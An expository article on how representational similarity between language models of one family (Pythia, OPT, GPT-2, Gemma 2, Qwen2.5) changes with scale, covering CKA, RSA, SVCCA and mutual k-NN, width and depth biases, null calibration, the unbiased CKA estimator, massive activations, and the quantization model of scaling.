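# How representational similarity between models of one family changes with model scale

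## What a model family is and what is compared across its sizes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers usually release language models in families, sets of models that share a design, a tokenizer and training data and differ mainly in size, from tens of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to hundreds of billions. Larger members predict text better, but it is less clear whether they represent a text in the same way as smaller ones, only in finer detail, or in a different way. To find out, researchers feed the same text to two models, record the activations inside each and measure how closely the activations agree. This agreement is called the models' representational similarity.

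### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses byte pair encoding, which Radford, Wu and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* as a middle ground between words and characters. It gives a frequent word its own token and splits a rare one into pieces. Two models with the same tokenizer split a text at the same places, so researchers can compare their activations token by token, which is one practical reason to compare models within a family.

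Nearly all of these models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of transformers that most later work on their internals uses. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Each part applies a linear map to the vector, computes something from the result and adds its output back to the vector. At any layer, the running total, called the residual stream, equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a linear map converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

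Here, a representation is the vector of activations a model produces for an input at a given layer, usually the residual stream at that point. The number of dimensions in the residual stream is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the seventeenth number in two models' vectors to represent the same thing, even if the models have the same width, which models of different sizes usually don't. A comparison must either use a property that rotation doesn't change, such as which inputs lie close to which, or learn a map from one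 space to the other.

Comparing models of different depths also requires a rule for pairing their layers. The usual rule is to match layers by relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its model. Layer 12 of 24 is therefore paired with layer 18 of 36, since both have a relative depth of 0.5. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, chose layers this way in models with 16 to 80 layers, mostly at relative depths of one half or three quarters. The rule is convenient, but it assumes that a deeper model spreads the same sequence of steps over more layers, and that assumption is part of what needs testing.

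### Features and sparse autoencoders

Two sets of vectors can be very similar without anyone knowing which properties of the input they both represent. To find out, researchers look at features. A feature is a direction in a representation that stands for a property of the input. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis, called superposition, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This would make features harder to find than if each dimension held one. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more features than that, some of them must overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as any one piece of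 text activates only a few features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used,

c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc,

where each row of the matrix M is one dictionary feature, the vector c records how active each feature is (ReLU sets negative values to zero), and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in c and so pushes most of its entries to zero, and the researcher chooses α to trade one against the other. The researcher also chooses how large the dictionary is relative to the width. At a ratio of two, a model of width 512 gets 1,024 features.

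One feature they found is active only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the score of the token "s" dropped most, as expected if the feature helps the model finish possessives and words like "let's". Two other features respond to apostrophes, one in words like "they'll" and another in words like "don't". Some features are harder to describe. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the first five features in one dictionary, and a language model used the descriptions to predict where each feature would be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. A dictionary also depends on its training run and settings, so a smaller one might have had one apostrophe feature instead of three.

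### The suites

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, use the term "scaling family" for architectures with similar components but varying width, depth or both. Similarity research uses the Pythia family most, because it was designed for this sort of study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and trained all eight again on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model processed the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in batches of two million. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model (copies of its weights at successive points in training). They prioritized consistency over performance, even giving the small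 models a layer design usually recommended only for large ones.

The table gives the dimensions of the eight models. The non-embedding parameter count excludes the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and Biderman and colleagues recommend using it to measure model size in most analyses. The last column gives accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

| Model | Non-embedding parameters | Layers | Width | LAMBADA accuracy |
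|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 0.185 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 0.328 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.516 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 0.562 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.616 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.647 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.673 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.705 |

From top to bottom the models get wider, mostly deeper, and better at their task. But from the 410M model to the 1.0B model, depth falls from 24 layers to 16 while width doubles. A plot of similarity against parameter count therefore mixes changes in width, depth and task performance.

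A few pairs come closer to a controlled comparison. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, and the larger is twice as wide. The 1.0B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, but the 2.8B has attention heads of an unusual size. Even in these pairs, the models differ in learning rate and in how well they predict text. The second difference complicates a finding by Brown and colleagues that the layers within a single Pythia model resemble each other more as models grow to 1 billion parameters. They acknowledged that their result is equally consistent with similarity rising as loss (the average prediction error) falls, regardless of size. Researchers can partly address this by comparing the finished small model with a Pythia checkpoint of the large model, saved when its loss was the same, though the two models will then have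 had different amounts of training.

The OPT family from Meta covers a wider range of sizes. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists nine models, from 125 million parameters (12 layers, width 768) to 175 billion (96 layers, width 12,288), and depth never falls from one size to the next. OPT-350M and OPT-1.3B have the same layer counts and widths as Pythia's 410M and 1.4B, so OPT also has a pair of models that differ in width but not depth. Training was less uniform than in Pythia. Batch sizes ranged from half a million to four million tokens depending on the model, and the team lowered the largest model's learning rate partway through training when its loss diverged. Biderman and colleagues note that the OPT training set is not public and that few intermediate checkpoints are public.

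GPT-2 has the most regular geometry, with four sizes of 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers and widths of 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. Its paper lists 117 million parameters for the smallest model, a count that OpenAI later corrected to 124 million. Perplexity, an exponentiated form of the loss, falls on the WikiText-103 benchmark from 37.5 for the smallest model to 17.5 for the largest, so quality improves with size in this family too.

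Newer families hold fewer things constant across sizes. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, with 26, 42 and 46 layers and widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608. The 2B trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 9B on 8 trillion and the 27B on 13 trillion. The training objective also differs. The 27B learned by ordinary next-token prediction, while the two smaller models learned by distillation, which means matching the probabilities that a larger model gives to every candidate for the next token. If the 2B and 9B were more alike than the 9B and 27B, size would be only one possible reason. Shape also makes some difference at a fixed size. The team built two versions of the 9B with equal parameter counts, and the deeper one averaged 52.0 on four benchmarks, while the wider one averaged 50.8.

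*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes models in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with one vocabulary and a training set of 18 trillion tokens. Depth also doesn't always increase with size in this family, as the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28. The models up to 3B use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, while the larger models use two separate matrices.

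### The three questions

Much interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside a network, studies small models in the hope that the findings will hold for large ones. Elhage and colleagues looked for patterns that would apply to larger models by studying transformers of at most two layers, without multilayer perceptrons, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M and 410M. Cost is part of the reason, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists poor scaling among the limits of mechanistic analysis. If representations change in kind as models grow, findings from the smallest models apply only to small models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which findings carry over from one model to another, and existing proposals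 conflict. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) predicts that findings about the early processing of input will transfer between architectures and that findings about late layers will not. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) concludes from six models that the type of attention predicts the structure of circuits (the sets of components that carry out a task) better than parameter count does. More encouragingly, Armstrong and colleagues transferred directions, such as the one behind refusal, between models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap in size made little difference once they had suitable data for the mapping.

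The claim that larger members of a family resemble each other more than smaller members do is independent of the claim that a small model resembles a large one, though people often confuse the two. If Pythia-70M and Pythia-12B score 0.6 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 (CKA, centered kernel alignment, is the most common), that score doesn't show whether the 6.9B and 12B models are more similar to each other than the 70M and 160M models are. The large models could agree closely on a representation that no small model comes near, or every pair in the family could score 0.6.

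Neighbouring models at the top of the family might look more alike simply because they are closer in relative size. The 12B has only 1.8 times the non-embedding parameters of the 6.9B, whereas the 160M has 4.5 times those of the 70M. Comparing models of the same size trained from different seeds, the random starting points of training runs, avoids this problem. But Biderman and colleagues trained only one copy of each model, having estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), varying both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches, but Pythia has no such repeats above 410M.

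A feature in one model's sparse dictionary recurs at another size if the other model's dictionary contains a feature that is active on the same inputs and, in the stricter version, has the same effect on the output. The result can depend on which model's features are being matched. Most of a small model's features might have matches in a large model even if many of the large model's features have none in the small one. Matches need not be one to one, since a single apostrophe feature in one model could correspond to three in another. Researchers often set dictionary size as a multiple of model width, so the larger model may get a larger dictionary simply because it is wider. At a ratio of two, Pythia-70M would have 1,024 entries and Pythia-12B would have 10,240.

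There are three competing accounts of how a small model's layers correspond to a larger model's, which Pythia-70M, with 6 layers, and Pythia-12B, with 36, can illustrate. The first is that the small model equals the first layers of the large one. Layer 3 should then match layer 3, and the large model's last thirty layers should have no counterpart. This can't be exactly right for the small model's last layer, because it has to produce a prediction and the large model's sixth layer does not. The second is that the small model runs through the whole computation in fewer steps, so layer 3 should match layer 18, and layer 6 should match layer 36. The third is that the small model has fewer features. Each of its layers would then hold part of what the corresponding large layer holds, so one could compute the small model's representation from the large one's but not the reverse.

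A small model may well have both fewer steps and fewer features than a large one. A map that predicts the small model's activations from the large model's better than the reverse isn't decisive evidence, since it has 5,120 numbers to predict from instead of 512. The two answers that rely on depth also don't fit every pair of Pythia models. The 410M model has eight more layers than the 1.0B model, so it can't be the larger model's first layers or a version of it with fewer steps.

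## How similarity is measured and how model size distorts it

Every similarity score starts from two tables of activations, one from a layer of each model. For n inputs, usually tokens in running text, tables X and Y each have n rows, with d_x and d_y columns respectively, where d_x and d_y are the widths of the two layers. Row i of both tables corresponds to the same input. The researcher first subtracts each column's mean so that the score depends only on differences between inputs.

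### Four scores and what each ignores

Linear CKA compares inner products. The table K = XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first model, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, and L = YYᵀ holds the same for the second model. Both have n rows and n columns whatever the widths. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables:

CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL)) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

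Here tr(KL) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The appendix to Brown and colleagues' Pythia study omits the square root from the denominator of the first form. Without it, two identical representations would not score 1, and doubling every activation would change the result. Their main text gives the standard definition, so the omission is probably a misprint.

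Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses distances instead. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y),

where D_X and D_Y are the lists and ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) first reduces each table to its leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It then looks for a weighted sum of the first model's components and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible, then for another such pair uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is the average of the r correlations:

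SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_r) / r.

Mutual k-NN compares neighbourhoods. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first model and N_Y(i) the same set in the second, then

mutual k-NN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

| Score | What leaves it unchanged | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, multiplying everything by one constant | Stretching some directions more than others |
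| RSA with straight-line distance | The same, and anything else that keeps the order of the distances | Stretching that reorders the distances |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear map within the components it keeps | A change in which components it keeps |
| Mutual k-NN | Anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | Swapping near neighbours for others |

The entry for RSA depends on the distance measure. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. With that distance, RSA does change under rotation, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

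A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose two models represent each of the words "cat", "dog", "chat" and "chien" (the last two are French for "cat" and "dog") with two numbers, the first for the language and the second for the animal. Model A represents the words, in that order, as (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Model B represents them as (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Both models hold the same information, but A separates the words mainly by language and B mainly by animal.

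- **CKA is 0.22.** XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 36, XᵀY has 12 and 12, and all other entries are zero. The numerator is 12² + 12² = 288. The denominator is √(36² + 4²) · √(4² + 36²) = 1,312.
- **RSA is 0.5.** In A, "cat" is 2 away from "dog" and 6 away from "chat". In B those distances trade places, while "cat" and "chien" are 6.3 apart in both.
- **SVCCA is 1 if it keeps both components,** because dividing A's first number by three and tripling its second gives B exactly. If it keeps only the largest component of each model, which holds 90% of the variance, it compares language with animal and gives 0.
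- **Mutual k-NN with k = 1 is 0.** The nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in A and "chat" in B, and the other three words change neighbours in the same way.

If B had been a rotated copy of A, all four scores would be 1. The values in the example are all correct, but they measure different things. A high SVCCA means that a linear map could transform much of one representation into the other, which is also the idea behind stitching. A high CKA means that the same differences between inputs are similarly prominent in both models.

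Scores also give conflicting results for real models, even when they are unaffected by the same transformations. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven models of about 7 billion parameters, including Pythia and OPT, using four scores unaffected by rotation and scale. The scores ranked the pairs of models quite differently, with an average rank correlation between two scores of 0.35 on a test of common sense and 0.65 on a programming test. The text mattered as much as the score, since the average correlation between a score's results on the two tests was 0.34. A claim that two models are similar should therefore specify both the score and the kind of text used.

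### Width

Model size also distorts CKA, separately from the choice of text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations get a CKA above zero, and that this baseline rises with width. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariances between their columns are all zero, but in a finite sample each entry of the covariance matrix XᵀY/(n − 1) differs from zero by a random amount with variance 1/(n − 1). CKA sums the squares of all d_x · d_y entries, so these errors add up instead of cancelling, and the expected sum is d_x · d_y/(n − 1).

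For two models of equal width d, dividing by the terms in the denominator leaves a baseline of roughly d/n as long as d is much smaller than n. At larger widths, sampling noise inflates the denominator as well, and for Gaussian data the baseline becomes

CKA ≈ d / (n + d).

With n = 1,024 inputs, this value is 0.33 at width 512 and 0.80 at width 4,096. For unequal widths d_x and d_y, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) gives the general form 1/√((1 + n/d_x)(1 + n/d_y)).

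Mutual k-NN also has a baseline, but it doesn't depend on width. If the representations are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in the second model are a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of its neighbours in the first model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01.

The next table applies both formulas to the widths of some Pythia models, with independent Gaussian noise in place of their activations.

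| Widths compared | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, 70M and 160M (512 and 768) | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| CKA, 70M and 12B (512 and 5,120) | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| CKA, 6.9B and 12B (4,096 and 5,120) | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mutual k-NN with k = 10, any pair | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

With 1,024 inputs, noise alone would reproduce the finding that larger models in a family resemble each other more than smaller ones do. Using more inputs shrinks this effect, but with 10,000, the two widest models would still have a similarity score of 0.31 by chance.

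The cause is the diagonal of K and L, where each input is compared with itself. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the entries off the diagonal are small compared with those on it. K and L then look alike even if the models' representations are unrelated. The estimate is also inflated when the representations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for pairs of Gaussian representations with a common signal and a fixed number of inputs, the ordinary CKA estimate approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true value. If the true CKA is 0.25, then with 1,024 inputs the estimate would be about 0.50 at width 512 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

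Model width hardly distorts RSA and SVCCA scores. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA between unrelated representations stayed near zero at every width, and SVCCA barely changed with width because it first reduces both representations to a small, fixed number of components.

Real activations are less noisy than these examples suggest, because they don't vary equally in all directions. A common measure of how many directions really count is the participation ratio,

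γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. If all d components have the same variance, γ equals d, and if one component has nearly all of it, γ is close to 1. For correlated Gaussian data, γ takes the place of d in the baseline. A layer of width 4,096 with 300 effective dimensions would have a baseline of about 0.23 at 1,024 inputs instead of 0.80. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found large differences between language models in this respect. Some need only one or two components to cover 50 to 90% of the variance in their middle layers, and others need hundreds at every depth. The width formula therefore gives something like a worst case, and a researcher can't correct a published score by subtracting d/(n + d).

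### Depth

Many studies score every layer of one model against every layer of the other and report the best match. Even if all the true similarities are zero, the highest of many noisy scores will usually be above a typical one, and deeper models produce more scores. Comparing Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M gives 6 × 12 = 72 scores, while comparing the 6.9B and 12B models gives 32 × 36 = 1,152.

Gröger and colleagues bound the effect. If M is the number of layer pairs, and chance scores have mean μ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread σ, the expected maximum is at most

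μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. The bound grows slowly. Going from 72 pairs to 1,152 raises √(log M) from 2.07 to 2.66, or by 28%. It doesn't require the layers to be independent, and since neighbouring layers in a real model are much alike, the actual inflation should be smaller. Depth is therefore usually the lesser problem, but it adds to the width problem, since deeper models also tend to be wider and their chance scores start from a higher μ. A researcher who fixes the layer pairs in advance by relative depth avoids this inflation.

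### Null calibration

Null calibration corrects both distortions by measuring what chance would produce for the two models at hand. The method of Gröger and colleagues works like this:

1. Choose the number to report, such as the CKA of one layer pair or the maximum over all layer pairs, and compute it from the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's tables, so that each input in the first model meets a random input in the second. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
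3. Compute the same number again from the shuffled data, including the search for the maximum if there was one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times with new shuffles.
5. Put the real result s and the shuffled results in order, and take as the threshold τ the value that about 95% of them don't exceed. With 200 shuffles there are 201 values, and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
6. Report max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)), which is zero at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match.

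Shuffling destroys the correspondence between the models but doesn't change their width, depth or distribution of activations, so the shuffled scores contain the same inflation as the real one. The earlier Gaussian example, with a true CKA of 0.25, shows the effect of the rescaling. At width 512, the estimate is 0.50 and the threshold is just above 0.33, which gives (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.25. At width 4,096, the estimate is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, which again gives about 0.25. Subtracting the threshold without rescaling would have given 0.17 and 0.05, making the wider models look less alike.

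Using one shuffle for all layers matters because a model's layers resemble each other. Separate shuffles would make the chance scores more independent than in the real comparison, which would tend to make their maximum too high. In a simulation with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, correcting each layer pair before taking the maximum still let scores rise with depth, while calibrating the maximum itself kept them stable.

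The procedure takes little compute for CKA, because each shuffle only reorders a table of inner products that is computed once. On a single older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair. The procedure works for any score with a known maximum, and it noticeably weakens some published trends with model scale.

Its main assumption is that the rows are interchangeable, but tokens from the same passage are not, since they share a topic and often a sentence. Shuffling them freely breaks up resemblances between tokens that are unrelated to the match between the models, which can set the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data, such as exchanging whole blocks. For language models, this would mean exchanging passages of equal length while keeping the order of tokens within each.

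The threshold is also easy to beat. When the same team compared language models with image models, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance. Two models from one family that read the same tokens will almost certainly do so too. The size of the calibrated score is more informative than its significance, but it has no absolute meaning, so a calibrated CKA of 0.3 isn't comparable with a calibrated mutual k-NN of 0.3.

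### The unbiased estimator

For CKA there is an older remedy, which removes the diagonal directly. Let K₀ and L₀ be K and L with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The unbiased estimator replaces tr(KL) with

H(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + (**1**ᵀK₀**1**)(**1**ᵀL₀**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK₀L₀**1**/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

and unbiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The two extra terms take over the job of centering. For unrelated representations the result is zero on average, so it is sometimes slightly negative.

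Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and unbiased CKA on pairs of random tables with 1,024 rows, keeping one table at 1,024 columns and widening the other from 10 to 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose as the second table widened, while unbiased CKA stayed at zero. They then compared image-recognition networks with recordings of human brain activity. Ordinary CKA gave almost the same scores after they shuffled the recordings, so most of the apparent similarity did not depend on which image a person was viewing. Unbiased CKA fell to zero on the shuffled data. In simulations, the calibrated CKA of Gröger and colleagues closely matched the unbiased estimator.

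Brown and colleagues used the unbiased estimator on Pythia, computing CKA on single sequences of 1,024 tokens and averaging over 1,000 of them. The estimator matters here because the widest model in their comparison had four times as many dimensions as there were tokens in a batch. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, instead average H over the batches for the numerator and for each term of the denominator, and divide only at the end. Their estimate converges to the same value whatever the batch size. By their own description, Brown and colleagues divided within each batch and averaged the ratios, which does not guarantee this.

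The estimator is only a partial alternative to calibration. It exists only for CKA, and it does nothing about picking the best of many layer pairs. Chun and colleagues add a subtler objection. The estimator corrects for having a limited sample of inputs, but not for having a limited sample of features. They had in mind brain recordings, where electrodes reach only some of the neurons. If two recordings with Q_a and Q_b neurons sample the same representation with γ effective dimensions, unbiased CKA comes out at about

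1/√((1 + (γ − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ − 1)/Q_b))

instead of 1, however many inputs there are.

Every neuron in a language model's layer can be observed, so none are missing from the measurement. But a narrow model may have to represent many features in few dimensions, and the formula suggests that this could lower CKA. Suppose that every Pythia model held the same representation with 2,000 effective dimensions, and that each model's neurons were a random sample of it. Unbiased CKA would then be 0.24 between the 70M and 160M models and 0.70 between the 6.9B and 12B models. With only 50 effective dimensions, both pairs would score above 0.9. The lower score would reflect a real difference in the narrow models' geometry, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that they represent different things. Calibration by shuffling wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it corrects only for the score that unrelated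 representations would get.

### A few very large activations

CKA also gives great weight to whatever varies most. Nguyen and colleagues write it in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is the variance of component i in the first model, and uᵢ is the vector of the n inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are the corresponding quantities for the second model. When one component in each model holds nearly all the variance, the other terms are negligible and CKA is roughly ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the squared cosine of the angle between u₁ and v₁.

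In the four-word example, one large value shared by both models is enough to raise CKA sharply. If each word gets a third number, 10 for "cat" and 0 for the rest in both models, CKA rises from 0.22 to 0.89, although model A still separates the words by language and model B by animal. If the third number for "cat" is 100, CKA exceeds 0.999.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in large image classifiers. A small group of images, such as those with a blue background, produced much larger activations than the rest, which made long runs of layers look nearly identical. The pattern disappeared in all three networks they checked when they left out the 10% of images with the most influence. When the same network was trained from another seed, images with white backgrounds produced the large activations instead. Large activations can therefore make two layers look more alike than they otherwise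 are, or make two networks of identical design look unrelated.

Language models have at least two kinds of extreme activation. Massive activations are huge values in a few dimensions at particular tokens, often the first in a text. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) defines outlier dimensions as dimensions of the last layer with extreme values for most inputs. It found them in many models, including Pythia-12B, and traced them to a tendency to predict frequent words.

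Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in the middle layer lies along the first principal component. In most of their models almost all of it does:

| Model | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% |
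| Pythia-160M | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

For Pythia-160M and 6.9B, these shares nearly determine the result. If the two first components agree perfectly, CKA in the middle layers is at least 0.996, even if the models have nothing else in common. CKA stays below 0.12 if the first components are uncorrelated, however well everything else matches. The width baseline is close to zero in such layers because they have so few effective dimensions, but an ordinary CKA there barely measures how the models represent most words.

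Neither null calibration nor the unbiased estimator helps, because the models really do agree on which tokens get huge activations, even if that agreement isn't very interesting. Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowers the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. The choice of tokens may also explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* lists the closely related Llama-3-8B among the models without very large activations. Where dropping a token isn't enough, a researcher can remove the first component from both models and compute CKA on the rest.

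The other scores differ in how much a few extreme dimensions or tokens distort them. SVCCA gives equal weight to each component it keeps, but if it chooses components by their share of the variance, one huge component can keep the others from being selected. Klabunde and colleagues warn that a few dimensions can also mask differences in scores that use cosine similarity, which would include RSA with cosine distance. A handful of extreme tokens has little effect on mutual k-NN, because they drop out of the other tokens' neighbourhoods. The score is more sensitive to a dimension that varies widely across ordinary tokens, because that dimension then determines which tokens are neighbours.

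### What a cross-size comparison should report

- The number of inputs, the kind of text, and whether the first token of each passage is included.
- The width of each model, and whether CKA is the ordinary or the unbiased version.
- How the layers were paired, and the number of pairs searched if the result is a maximum.
- The raw score together with the threshold from shuffled data, with shuffles that keep passages intact.
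- At least one score of overall geometry, such as CKA, and one of neighbourhoods, such as mutual k-NN.
- The share of variance on the first principal component in each model, and the score without that component.
- The score between two seeds of the same size, where they exist, as a realistic upper reference point.

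## What theories of scaling predict

The four accounts below explain why larger models predict text better, and each implies something about what a small and a large model should have in common. They differ on what a larger model gains: more skills, a cleaner copy of the same features, less dependence on its random starting point, or a representation closer to one that all good models share. Most were developed to explain loss and don't compare representations across sizes, so several of the predictions are inferences from the accounts.

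### More skills, learned in order of use

As a model family grows, its loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly a power of the number of parameters. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this curve averages over many small jumps. In their quantization model, what a language model knows consists of discrete skills and facts, such as how to continue a sequence of numbers, and a model either has a skill or lacks it. Training picks up the most widely used skills first. The share of predictions that rely on the k-th most used skill is

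p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α sets how quickly use falls off and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters has ten times the skills, and the removable part of its loss falls as N^−α for N parameters. A small model's skills are always a subset of a larger one's.

This nesting can look like convergence. If use of the k-th most used skill falls as k^−1.5, the skills beyond rank n account for roughly 0.76/√n of all use, which is 7.6% for n = 100, 2.4% for n = 1,000 and 0.8% for n = 10,000. Models with 100 and 1,000 skills share a tenth of their combined skills, as do models with 1,000 and 10,000. But the skills that only the larger model has account for about 5% of use in the first pair and under 2% in the second.

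A similarity score computed on running text weights each skill by how often the text uses it. Suppose that each token relies on one skill, and that two models represent a token differently only when just one of them has that skill. The smaller pair of models then differs on 5% of tokens and the larger pair on under 2%, so the score rises with size even though the overlap in skills hasn't changed. A count of matching features would not rise, because it gives rare and common features equal weight.

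The effect depends heavily on how fast use falls off. From the losses of six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083, which implies that use falls as k^−1.083. With this much flatter curve, nesting produces only a slight trend:

| Skills in the two models | Share of combined skills in common | Unshared use if it falls as k^−1.5 | Unshared use if it falls as k^−1.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
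| 100 and 1,000 | 10% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 10% | 1.7% | 9% |

Pythia's uneven steps in size matter more. If skills are proportional to non-embedding parameters, the 70M and 160M models share 22% of their combined skills, while the 6.9B and 12B models share 57%. Comparing two pairs with nearly equal size ratios avoids this problem. The 1.0B model has about 9.5 times as many non-embedding parameters as the 160M, and the 12B has about 9.4 times as many as the 1.4B.

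Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and some subtasks appeared far more often than others. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask had a rough size threshold below which networks failed. The evidence from language is weaker. The team took 10,000 tokens that Pythia-70M predicted confidently and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Group size fell as rank to the power −1.24, compared with an expected −1.083, but the team estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

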